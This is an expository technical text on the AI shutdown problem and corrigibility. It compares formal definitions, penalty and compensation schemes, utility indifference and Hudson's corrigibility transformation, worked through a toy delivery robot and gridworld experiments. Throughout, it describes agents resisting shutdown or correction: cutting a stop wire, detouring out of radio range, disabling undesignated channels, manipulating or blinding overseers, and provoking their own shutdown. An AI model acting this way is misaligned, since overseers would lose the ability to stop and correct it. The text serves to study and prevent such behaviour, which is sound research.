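The best-known statement of safe shutdown is the list that Soares and colleagues drew up in 2015. It concerns a utility function U, built from a normal utility function for the agent's task and another that favours shutting down. They require that

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed;
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press;
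3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press;
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only in so far as these also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility.

Taken literally, the second criterion allows the delivery robot to cut its wire, because doing so doesn't prevent the overseer from pressing the button. The robot still violates the first criterion, because its objective assigns a value of 10 to carrying on after a press.

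The word "incentive" also needs a definition. In their proofs, Soares and colleagues take an action that lowers normal utility and makes a press less likely, and ask whether U still ranks it above a default action. They warn that this does not capture manipulation exactly. An agent might put extra effort into ensuring that a sub-agent obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. That action fits the same description as a manipulative one, but the fourth criterion requires it.

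The last two criteria conflict. Suppose an agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to a stop signal takes extra work. That work is desirable under the fourth criterion but wasteful under the fifth, and the list doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Requiring obedient sub-agents "at all costs" doesn't solve this, because the agent might then spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

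The list also doesn't define shutting down. On the building site, cutting all power at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling what the agent has built could keep parts of the agent running for days. To state a formal property, someone has to decide which states count as "off".

Some researchers reject the third criterion outright. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, arguing that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it instead of gathering resources or resisting control. Conitzer has also proposed an advanced AI whose primary goal is to be switched off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that Conitzer's guarantee requires developers to stop creating stronger AI once such a system has shut itself down, which no engineer can ensure. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that wants to be off but cannot reach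 the button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines safe shutdown by what happens rather than by incentives. In its model, the agent makes a first decision, the human either requests shutdown or does not, and the agent makes a second decision. The agent then either shuts down, along with any sub-agents, or carries on. The outcome has utility U for the human, where 0 is neutral. The definition has three conditions.

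Obedience means that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that the modeller sets the request to "stop", whether or not the human would have made one, and works out what follows. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, the agent's policy would otherwise leave her with lower expected utility than shutting it down. The agent has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability 1. Caution means that the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0.

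A policy that satisfies all three is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that it has non-negative expected utility for the human. If, given what the human knows when she decides, carrying on would be worse than shutdown, she requests shutdown because she is vigilant, and the agent shuts down because it is obedient. If carrying on would not be worse, she gets at least the value of shutdown whatever she requests. Averaged over everything she might know, the expected utility is therefore at least that of shutting down, which the caution condition requires to be at least 0.

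An example shows what each condition contributes. Suppose a trip is worth 10 to the overseer with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, and she can tell which if she watches. A shutdown is worth 0. If she stops the harmful trips and the robot obeys, the expected utility is 4. If she looks away, or if the robot ignores her, every trip goes ahead and the expected utility is −2. Now suppose the robot parks where a shutdown would block an ambulance exit, which makes a shutdown worth −20. She watches and the robot would obey, but she lets even the harmful trips continue because −10 is better than −20. The expected utility is again −2, and only the caution condition is violated.

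The intervention in the definition of obedience is also necessary. Carey and Everitt describe a weaker version, obedience "on distribution", which only forbids the agent from carrying on after a request that actually occurs. If no request ever comes, an agent satisfies this version even with its wire cut. Under the intervention, the modeller issues a request to the robot with the cut wire and finds it disobedient because it carries on.

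The definition has two limitations. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have much less need for a stop button. The definition also covers the agent and the human together, so whether a policy satisfies it can depend on how attentive the overseer is. However, a verifier can test whether the definition holds from behaviour, without assuming that the agent maximises anything.

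### Goals that persist through updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats shutdown as one kind of change to an agent's goal and includes the goal in the state of the Markov decision process. Overseers send changes through designated channels. To test a goal, the verifier compares the real model with an altered one in which the agent keeps its original goal even when overseers send a change. The goal is corrigible if, in every state, the set of optimal actions is the same in both models and stays the same when the alteration applies to only some of the later states.

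The idea is that an agent has no reason to interfere with updates if its best actions would be the same without them. The delivery robot's objective fails this test. In the real model, cutting the wire is worth 9 and going is worth 8, so cutting is best. In the altered model, a stop request leaves the robot's goal intact and it completes the trip, so going is worth 10 and beats cutting, which is still worth 9. A penalty of 3 for cutting lowers its value to 6, so going is best in both models and the objective passes.

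The test also detects an incentive to be switched off. If the robot's own button is a designated channel and the objective gives a large reward for being off, pressing the button is the only optimal action in the real model but not in the altered one.

The property covers only designated shutdown channels. In one of Hudson's experiments, the agent is meant to accept the designated kind of shutdown signal and disable the other kind. If a verifier designates the radio link but forgets the power cable, the proof therefore doesn't cover the cable. Hudson also notes that an AI may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else, which a test of incentives doesn't rule out.

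### Shutdown in particular circumstances

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the requirement, in which agents shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request, and requires the agent to obey requests, and not try to prevent them, only in specified circumstances C. He drops the ban on causing requests because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

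Thorstad's paper is about arguments for existential risk, so its C covers the cases in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. With this C, the requirement permits the delivery robot to cut its wire on any ordinary day. An engineer could choose a wider C, such as "a person is within ten metres", but the model must then record whether C holds. A robot that obeys only when C holds must also detect whether it does, and it may be wrong.

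The definitions disagree about ordinary conduct. In the table below, "the button" in the five criteria covers every stop channel, and Thorstad's circumstances are the catastrophic ones. Hudson's test and the criteria of Soares and colleagues apply to an objective that makes the behaviour optimal.

| Behaviour | Soares and colleagues | Carey and Everitt | Hudson | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the wire to finish an ordinary delivery | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
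| Presses its own button because carrying on would be catastrophic | forbidden | permitted if shutdown does no harm | forbidden if the button is a designated channel | permitted |
| Disables an undesignated stop channel on an ordinary day | forbidden | forbidden if requests can come that way | permitted | permitted |
| Takes a tunnel that blocks stop requests, only because it is the shortest route | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted on an ordinary day |

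For the delivery robot, the last row is a strong reason to prefer obedience as Carey and Everitt define it. The overseer cares whether the robot stops, and a robot out of contact in a tunnel does not stop, whatever its reasons for being there. The choice is less clear for an agent that has not yet been trained, because it has no behaviour to examine and a statement about incentives may be all that anyone can prove.

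Manipulation is another point of difference. Besides the five criteria, Soares and colleagues informally define a corrigible agent as one that must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers and should tend to repair or report broken safety measures. Carey and Everitt's conditions rule out deceiving the human to avoid a shutdown, but they allow other manipulation. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. Even a vigilant human need not stop the agent, because the human is still better off on balance.

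### Beliefs and the world

A property can concern what is true or what the agent believes, and the two are easy to confuse in a formula. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) recommend replacing the first kind with the second. Instead of G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they check G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". They gloss the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but it requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way therefore violates the formula, even though it fits the gloss.

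This makes verification much easier, because the checker can feed the agent every possible combination of sensor readings and examine its choices without needing a model of how the world produces those readings. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees cover the system's decisions but not their external effects.

Suppose that the delivery robot's button is broken 5 per cent of the time, and that a sensor reports its condition correctly 90 per cent of the time. The robot sets off only after a "working" reading. The button works and the sensor reads "working" in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent of all runs, while the button is broken and the sensor still reads "working" in 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent. Given a "working" reading, the robot's probability that the button works is therefore 0.855/0.86, or 99.4 per cent.

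Every run therefore satisfies the property "whenever the robot sets off, it assigns at least 99 per cent probability to its button working". But the robot sets off with a broken button in 0.5 per cent of all runs, which violates the property "the probability of setting off with a broken button is at most 0.001". Even though each robot's confidence would be justified, a fleet making a thousand trips a day would send out about five robots a day that nobody can stop.

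If the robot's probabilities are right, a belief property also implies a limit on what happens in the world. A robot that sets off only when it is at least 99 per cent sure the button works will set off with a broken button in at most 1 per cent of runs. This implication can fail when the probabilities are wrong. If the sensor wears out and is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the robot still assumes 90 per cent, the robot remains 99.4 per cent sure after each "working" reading and sets off with a broken button in 2 per cent of runs. The belief property still holds, so no check on the robot's reasoning would reveal a problem.

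Nayebi's corrigibility theorem contains both kinds of property. The off-switch term depends on the assistant's beliefs, so an assistant that unplugs a cable, wrongly believing it belongs to the printer, incurs no penalty from this term even if the cable carried the stop signal. Truthfulness depends instead on the actual state. If the delivery robot reports "my button works" after each "working" reading, about one report in 172 is false, and Nayebi's definition counts that report as untruthful even though the robot was sincere.

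### Corrigible and beneficial are separate properties

Nayebi proves that an agent that accepts correction will not necessarily do good, and that the converse also fails. The proof gives one policy as a counterexample for each direction, both in the one-round off-switch game.

In the first example, the assistant's action is worth −2 to the human in every state, and switching the assistant off is worth −1. The assistant always waits, sends only truthful messages and does as the human decides. It meets whichever of the five criteria apply in a single round. But the human approves everything, so the expected utility is −2.

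This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's theorem, because two of its conditions, vigilance and caution, fail. A vigilant human would have refused, since −1 is better than −2. The result would still have been negative, because shutting down is itself harmful here, which violates caution.

In the second example, the action is worth a small positive amount, say 0.5, and being off is worth 0. The assistant disables the off switch and acts, without saying anything or waiting. The expected utility is 0.5, so the policy is beneficial. The human has lost nothing so far, but she would lose a great deal if the same policy ran in a situation where the action was harmful.

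A verifier who wants both properties must therefore state and prove each one. Carey and Everitt's theorem gives one way to derive the second from the first, but it requires evidence about the overseer and the consequences of shutdown, which analyzing the agent alone cannot provide.

### Testing the written property

A property can be wrong in the same ways as a program, and the verifier can debug it similarly, by testing it on cases with known answers. For the delivery robot, the known-good policy is to go, and the known-bad policy is to cut the wire and then go. A third policy, pressing its own button at once, is also worth testing because it is safe but useless. In the table, "arrives" is true in both "delivered" and "ignored" because the parcel reaches the customer in both.

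| Property | Go | Cut, then go | Press own button |
|---|---|---|---|
| P≤0.01 [ F ignored ] | 0, true | 0.2, false | 0, true |
| P≤0.01 [ F≤1 ignored ] | 0, true | 0, true | 0, true |
| P≥0.9 [ F arrives ] | 0.8, false | 1, true | 0, false |
| P≥0.8 [ F delivered ] | 0.8, true | 0.8, true | 0, false |

The property in the first row distinguishes the good policy from the bad one. The property in the second row differs only in its limit of one step, but every possible policy satisfies it, because the robot needs two steps to cut the wire and ignore a request. A model checker would therefore report it as verified even for the bad policy.

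The good policy fails the property in the third row, which requires the parcel to arrive on at least 90 per cent of trips even though the overseer stops 20 per cent of them. To satisfy it, the robot would have to cut its wire on at least half its trips, so it would ignore a stop request on at least one trip in ten. No policy can satisfy both this property and the one in the first row. A verifier who tested only bad policies would have missed the conflict.

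The requirement in the fourth row is not about obedience, but it excludes the robot that switches itself off at the depot. Of the three policies, only "go" satisfies both this requirement and the one in the first row.

A property is vacuous if it is true for a reason unrelated to safety, usually because its condition never occurs. For example, G (request ⇒ F off) is true in any model without requests, so the verifier should also check that the probability of reaching a request is above 0. This check should use the policy being verified, because the agent may have persuaded its overseer never to make a request. The opposite fault is a condition that always holds. Nayebi's early definition of a working button had this fault, so even a smashed button satisfied it.

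Hudson's test can also be vacuous. If a robot starts with its wire already cut, no update ever takes effect, so the real and altered models are identical and any goal passes. Similarly, "every optimal policy is safe" is vacuously true of any objective that has no optimal policy. This cannot happen in a finite model with a fixed horizon, but it can happen when the horizon is not fixed. For example, if there is no deadline and the reward for a delivery rises towards 10 the longer the robot waits, without ever reaching it, then waiting one more step is always better and no policy is optimal.

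Known-bad policies are most useful when they are bad in a way that whoever wrote the property didn't anticipate. Carey and Everitt give an example for shutdown alignment, their property that an agent must shut down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not she asks. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It can still work out what she really wants, so it shuts down whenever it should and satisfies the property. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same policy is worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for a shutdown. Someone who had written down shutdown alignment in order to keep an agent under human control would learn from this policy that the property was too weak.

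The verifier should rerun these test policies whenever the model changes. When a trip takes one step, P≤0.01 [ F≤2 ignored ] is correctly false of the robot that cuts its wire. If a modeller later divides each trip into ten steps to represent requests made during a trip, reaching "ignored" takes at least eleven steps, so the formula becomes true of every policy.

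## Proving that an objective makes the safe action optimal

Some policies make the delivery robot cut its wire, so the verifier has to prove that none of them is optimal. It first finds an upper bound on the return (the expected total reward) after an unsafe choice, however well the agent acts afterwards. It then finds a lower bound on the return from a safe choice in the same state. If the lower bound for the safe choice is greater than the upper bound for the unsafe one, no optimal policy makes the unsafe choice in that state. The gap between the bounds is a margin that the verifier can compare with planning error.

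The upper bound must hold for every unsafe choice, but the lower bound has to hold for only one safe choice. Neither bound has to be exact. In a large model, "at most 10 per step for twenty steps" may be the best bound anyone can find. A loose bound leaves the proof valid but forces the designer to change the objective more than necessary.

### Penalties

The simplest change to an objective is a penalty for the unsafe act. Let q be the probability of a stop request on a trip, so that going returns 10(1 − q). Cutting the wire already costs 1, and the designer adds a further penalty p. The best the robot can do after cutting is to go, so cutting returns 9 − p. Going is therefore better when

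p > 10q − 1.

At q = 0.2, the added penalty must exceed 1. An added penalty of 2 gives going a margin of 1 over cutting.

To set the penalty, the designer has to know the value of a delivery, the probability q of a request and the horizon. If half of all trips brought a stop request, the threshold would be 4. For the robot with ten parcels, the threshold would be about 63, which is what it gains over the day by cutting. A designer who knows nothing about q can add a penalty above 9, which is enough for any single trip.

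*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for deterministic models, in which each action has one certain outcome. The designer lists the failure states, and the agent receives a penalty on entering one. A state is viable if some policy avoids failure from there forever. Suppose that from every other state, the agent is certain to fail within a fixed number of steps, whatever it does. Then there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy that starts in a viable state avoids failure and does the task as well as any safe policy can. Larger penalties are equally good in theory, but they can lead to poor exploration in training.

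With discount factor γ, the threshold is

p* = [ A(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (B − b)/γ − v ] / γᵀ.

Here A is the largest reward per step in a state that is not viable, B is the largest reward for a step that leads to such a state, b is the smallest reward for a step that leads to a viable state, and v is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any viable state. The formula follows from comparing the most an agent can earn by leaving the viable states with the least it can earn by staying. An agent that leaves earns at most B immediately and then at most A per step until it fails, when it receives a penalty of at least pγᵀ after discounting. An agent that stays earns at least b immediately and at least v from the next state.

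With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a worst case in which b and v are both 0, the threshold is about 23 if failure comes within 10 steps and about 2,150 if it can take 50. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts a distant failure. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. Early penalties also work better for the delivery robot, but for a different reason. If the designer penalises the ignored request instead of the cut wire, the robot incurs the penalty on only a fifth of its trips, so the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

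The size of the penalty needed for failure also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit and staying there, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite that was already certain to fail could still collect that reward before it failed.

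They acknowledge that the quantities in the formula are often hard to obtain. They also leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the returns, as is usual for a learned agent.

#### A miscounted step

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, also study deterministic models, but their agent stays in an unsafe state once it enters one and receives −C at every step from then on. They use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. Past a certain point it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately, so the driver has to slow down before that point. Let H be the largest number of steps between such a point of no return and the violation, and let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Their lemma states that safe actions are better than unsafe ones if

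C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

In the proof, an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H steps and −C per step after that, for a discounted return of at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the safe action's lower bound to exceed the unsafe action's upper bound and rearranging gives the lemma.

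This count is one step short because H starts at the point of no return, but the agent also collects a reward for the action that takes it there. With H = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma requires C to exceed about 0.11. At C = 0.2, an unsafe action can earn 1, then 0.9, and then lose 1.62, for a return of 0.28. The safe action may return 0, so the unsafe one is better even though C satisfies the lemma. An engineer who set the penalty just above the published threshold could therefore train an agent whose optimal policy is unsafe. Replacing H with H + 1 repairs the proof and raises the threshold in this example to about 0.23.

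#### Randomised policies

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to an agent without changing the agent's own policy. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees at the same step. The agent and the human share a reward that subtracts λ for each unsafe action and smaller amounts for asking and overseeing.

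If asking and overseeing together cost 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, a safe policy loses at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Overman and Bayati then assume a violation margin η, meaning that every policy that isn't safe commits a violation with probability at least η. By their argument, such a policy loses at least λη, so all optimal policies are safe when

λ > (cost per step) / ((1 − γ)η).

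For η = 0.01, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

These proofs need the violation margin because a policy can randomise. With an added penalty of 2, a delivery robot that cuts its wire with probability θ has an expected return of 8 − θ. This approaches the safe policy's return of 8 as θ shrinks, so no bound below 8 holds for every unsafe policy. In the oversight game, λη likewise shrinks towards zero as η does, for any fixed λ.

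The assumption often fails when policies can randomise freely. The delivery robot can ignore a request with any probability up to 0.2, however small, so no positive η exists for it. The verifier can avoid this problem by first considering only policies that always take the same action in a given state. A finite model has finitely many of these, so there is a smallest violation probability among the unsafe ones, which can serve as η. The conclusion then extends to randomised policies, because an optimal policy can randomise only among optimal actions.

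Overman and Bayati also subtract λ in full, although their objective discounts a late violation like any other reward. Suppose that every safe policy needs oversight at each step and so loses 10, while an unsafe policy needs none and has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at step 20. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,001, the unsafe policy's expected loss is only 1,001 × 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, so it scores higher than every safe policy. If a violation can come as late as step t, the verifier has to divide the threshold for λ by γᵗ, which raises it from 1,000 to about 8,200 in this example.

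In a simulated grid with patches of lava, Overman and Bayati trained both players with λ = 50 and a penalty of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, measured over 50 test runs at a time. The theorem doesn't explain this success. At the discount factor of 0.99 that they used for the original agent, it would require λ to exceed 20/η, even before the correction for late violations. A λ of 50 would therefore be enough only if every unsafe policy had more than a 40 per cent chance of a violation.

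#### Limits on risk

Penalties are poorly suited to requirements that allow a little risk. Suppose the robot may ignore a request on at most 1 per cent of its trips, and the designer wants the highest original return within that limit. The best policy cuts the wire on one trip in twenty and returns 8.05. No penalty makes this the only optimal policy. If the added penalty is below 1, the only optimal policy is to always cut the wire, and if it is above 1, the only optimal policy is to never cut it. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two is optimal, including always cutting. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example to show that penalties alone can't enforce a non-zero limit on risk. For a safety certificate, the designer can choose a penalty above 1. The robot then never cuts the wire, which satisfies the requirement and lowers the return by only 0.05 per trip.

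### Compensation for being shut down

The designer can reward the agent for being off instead of penalising resistance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by doing so.

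For the delivery robot, let the objective pay c whenever the robot reaches "off". Going now returns 10(1 − q) + qc, cutting still returns 9, and pressing its own button returns c. Going is better than cutting when c > 10 − 1/q, and better than pressing when c < 10. The payment is therefore safe in the window

10 − 1/q < c < 10,

which at q = 0.2 runs from 5 to 10. Below the window the robot cuts the wire, and above it the robot presses its own button.

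Going has its largest margin over the other actions at c = 9, where it returns 9.8 and both cutting and pressing return 9. At c = 7.5, the middle of the window, going is better than cutting by only 0.5. A payment of 9 also lies inside the window for every q between 0 and 1, which helps when the designer is unsure of q.

The designer still has to know what the work is worth. If a parcel is worth 8 instead of 10, a payment of 9 makes the robot switch itself off at the depot, since pressing the button returns 9 and going returns 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2. One remedy is to split "off" into two states and pay only when the overseer requested the shutdown. The robot then earns nothing by pressing its own button. But if the payment exceeds the value of the parcel, the robot still gains from a request, so it has a reason to drive alarmingly until the overseer makes one.

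Utility indifference replaces the fixed shutdown reward with the reward the agent would have expected without the shutdown. The designer has to decide at which point to calculate this expectation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this choice for agents that learn a person's preferences by working with them. In the simplest version, the shutdown reward equals what the agent expects to earn once it has reached the state with the shutdown button. The agent may then still gain by avoiding that state, and small changes to the rewards can determine whether it does. The paper suggests basing the shutdown reward on what the agent would earn if it avoided shutdown.

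If an agent receives the full value of carrying on even when it is stopped, it plans as though nobody will ever stop it. At c = 10, for example, going returns 10 whatever q is. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and present methods for producing it in partially observed models.

Such an agent has no reason to prepare for a stop request. If the robot's radio receiver needs a new battery that costs 0.1, a robot with c = 10 won't buy it, because receiving the request is worth no more than missing it. Carey and Everitt object on similar grounds that a utility-indifferent agent may build sub-agents that don't obey shutdown. Their proof that the method can work assumes that the agent can always obey at its second decision, whatever it did at its first, and that it keeps the human vigilant. Even with these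 assumptions, the proof establishes only a weak form of their shutdown property.

Rewards that depend on the agent's own expectations create another problem. In the forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson notes that utility indifference gives the agent a strong incentive to manipulate its beliefs. A robot that could convince itself that its parcel was worth 100 would receive a reward of 100 when the overseer stopped it.

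*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when this is costly. The delivery robot has a safe window only because cutting the wire has a cost. If that cost were k instead of 1, the lower limit would be 10 − k/q, so the window would run from 9.5 to 10 at k = 0.1 and disappear at k = 0. The rival proposal in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* relies on a similar cost. It aims for agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, and so won't accept a cost to change the timing. Humans then have to make sure that preventing or causing a shutdown always has at least a small cost.

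### Routes that nobody listed

The robot may also have ways to avoid a stop request that don't involve the wire. Suppose it can take a detour through an area without radio reception, and the lost time lowers its return by 0.5. No request reaches it there, so the detour returns 9.5. The designer doesn't know about this route and has set the penalty and the payment with only the wire in mind.

| Objective | Go | Cut the wire | Detour | Press own button |
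|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Added penalty of 2 for cutting | 8 | 7 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Payment of 9 for being off | 9.8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

The penalty stops the robot from cutting the wire but leaves the detour as the best choice. The payment discourages both, because it reduces what the robot loses when somebody stops it. Without the payment, the robot loses an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 in deliveries by going. With it, the expected loss is 0.2 × (10 − 9) = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 the robot would lose by taking the detour.

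In general, going returns 10 − q(10 − c), and a route that costs d and blocks every request returns 10 − d. Going is better when

d > q(10 − c).

The verifier therefore needs evidence that every route costs more than q(10 − c), but not a complete list of routes. Raising the payment to 9.9 lowers this limit from 0.2 to 0.02. It also cuts the advantage that going has over pressing the button from 0.8 to 0.08, so a robot with a small planning error may switch itself off more often.

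No reward c inside the window deters the robot from taking a route that saves time. If a tunnel without reception is 0.3 quicker than the road, c would have to exceed 11.5 to keep the robot out of the tunnel, and the robot would then press its own button instead.

A penalty can cover unlisted routes if the designer applies it to ignoring a request instead of to cutting the wire. A blocked route then returns 10 − d − qp, and going is better under the same condition as before, with p in place of c. The penalty can also exceed 10 without giving the robot a reason to press its button. However, somebody has to record requests that the robot never received. The penalty also doesn't cover routes that prevent the overseer from making a request, such as blocking her camera.

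Hudson illustrates this last problem in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. On its way to a target, the agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the objective penalises refusing requests, the best policy is to detour first to a button that disables the tile. If the objective rewards accepting requests enough, the best policy is to keep returning to the tile until a request comes. A designer could also penalise using the button, but Hudson points out that this approach fails when there are too many workarounds to list or when the AI finds one that people missed.

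### The corrigibility transformation

The version of Hudson's paper dated August 2026 gives a procedure for turning nearly any objective into one that favours accepting updates, including shutdown, through designated channels. The designer does the following:

1. Give every action two versions, one that accepts any update arriving during the action and one that rejects it at no cost.
2. For each action, calculate the return under the original objective if the agent rejects updates during that action and then keeps pursuing the original objective.
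3. Use this number as the immediate reward for both versions of the action.
4. Add a bonus δ to the reward for the accepting version.
5. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only its immediate reward.
6. Pay the reward when the agent selects the action, before it carries the action out.

With δ = 1, the delivery robot's rewards are as follows:

| Action | Rejecting | Accepting |
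|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 11 |
| Cut the wire | 9 | 10 |
| Detour | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Press own button | 0 | 1 |

A robot that can reject stop requests always completes its delivery, so cutting a wire or taking a detour would only lower its score. Under the original objective, it scores highest if it goes and rejects any request. Under the new objective, going and accepting earns the same reward plus the bonus, so the robot does that instead. It gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not a request comes.

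The designer doesn't need to know q or choose a payment from a window. The bonus is the same for every action, so it can be arbitrarily large. A larger bonus widens the margin over rejecting but not the margin over a blocking route, which equals the cost of that route. For the detour, that cost is 0.5 for any δ.

#### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in his sense, meaning that its optimal actions stay the same if designated updates have no effect. The reward for each action is its value when the agent rejects updates, so it doesn't depend on what would happen if an update took effect. Because the discount factor is 0, later rewards don't affect which actions are optimal. Disabling the updates therefore changes neither the rewards nor the set of optimal actions.

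By the same theorem, the transformation does not reduce performance until somebody requests an update. The transformed goal has an optimal policy that takes the same actions as the optimal policy of an agent that has the original goal and can reject updates, except that it accepts them. Both policies earn the same expected return up to the first request. The delivery robot earns 8 on average after the transformation, compared with 10 for a robot that rejects every request, and the whole difference comes from trips on which the overseer wanted it to stop.

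These results require that the original reward not depend on which goal the agent has, which excludes an agent that values keeping its goal for its own sake. The performance result also requires that an action have the same consequences whatever the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal stays in place. This second condition would fail if people treated an agent differently because they knew its goal, although Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. He also assumes for simplicity that rejecting updates is the best choice under the original objective. Where it isn't, the designer uses the better of the two versions as the reward.

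A footnote adds an important practical condition, that blocking updates must carry some penalty. If the detour had no penalty, going and taking the detour would both earn 11, and an optimal policy could take the detour every time. The goal would still count as corrigible, because the detour would be equally good if stop requests had no effect. Hudson therefore recommends building the update channels so that disrupting them carries at least a slight penalty. The theorem doesn't establish that this penalty exists, so the verifier has to check it separately.

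Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents. The agent can also reject updates to its sub-agents, so it has no reason to build incorrigible ones for protection. The objective subtracts a penalty for creating an incorrigible agent, and this penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest returns of any actions. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Hudson concedes that nobody has a comprehensive definition of creating an agent, so the designer again depends on a list that may be incomplete.

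#### Objections

The transformation requires good estimates of how much each action would return if the agent rejected updates. Outside small models, a neural network has to supply them. If its estimates can be off by up to 0.3, going could appear to be worth 9.7 and the detour 9.8, and the robot would take the detour. To rule this out, the verifier needs a bound on the error in the objective that is less than half the smallest return the robot could lose by taking a blocking route.

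A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that learning these estimates requires first running the agent where it can resist updates, which seems feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that developers could start from a pretrained model that already predicts the world well, and that any training outside a simulation has this difficulty. Neither point removes the risk during training, when the agent has a working veto and may not yet have learned not to use it. The same reader pointed out that most current training methods adjust a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated return. Hudson suggested adding a second output to the network that estimates returns, and using those estimates to adjust the policy.

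They also disagreed about how agents make decisions. The method assumes an agent that considers only what its present action causes. The reader argued that language models can reason in other ways, for instance by treating a choice as a rule they will follow on every similar occasion. Such an agent could see a benefit in rejecting updates, even though the immediate reward doesn't include that benefit. Hudson expects training to favour the reasoning he assumes, but he lists the method's dependence on it among the biggest limitations.

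#### Experiments

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld where the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile shut the agent down with probability 0.9 unless the agent had disabled it with a button. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent could also refuse its requests directly. The goal was worth 32. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times and then tested it. With both tiles active at the start, the results were as follows:

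| Training objective | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6.3% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9.4% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Ordinary, unable to refuse | 0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

Since the designated tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every one. They reached the goal in all 64 runs when the designated tile was inactive from the start, so they had not just learned to fail. Most of the agents that couldn't refuse a request disabled the tile instead, which shows that removing one form of resistance is not enough.

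The reward of 128 is four times the value of the goal, so an optimal agent would have accepted shutdown whenever it could, and would even have returned to the tile to wait for a request. These agents accepted shutdown in only 6 of 64 runs, which shows that their training had left them far from optimal for their own objective. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what this training procedure produces, but little about the theorem, which concerns optimal policies.

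In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for picking either ripe or unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents accepted the update in about 5 per cent of test environments. Transformed agents accepted it in 95 to 98 per cent, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting the update did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96 per cent, but accepted it in only 74 per cent of environments where fruit was scarce.

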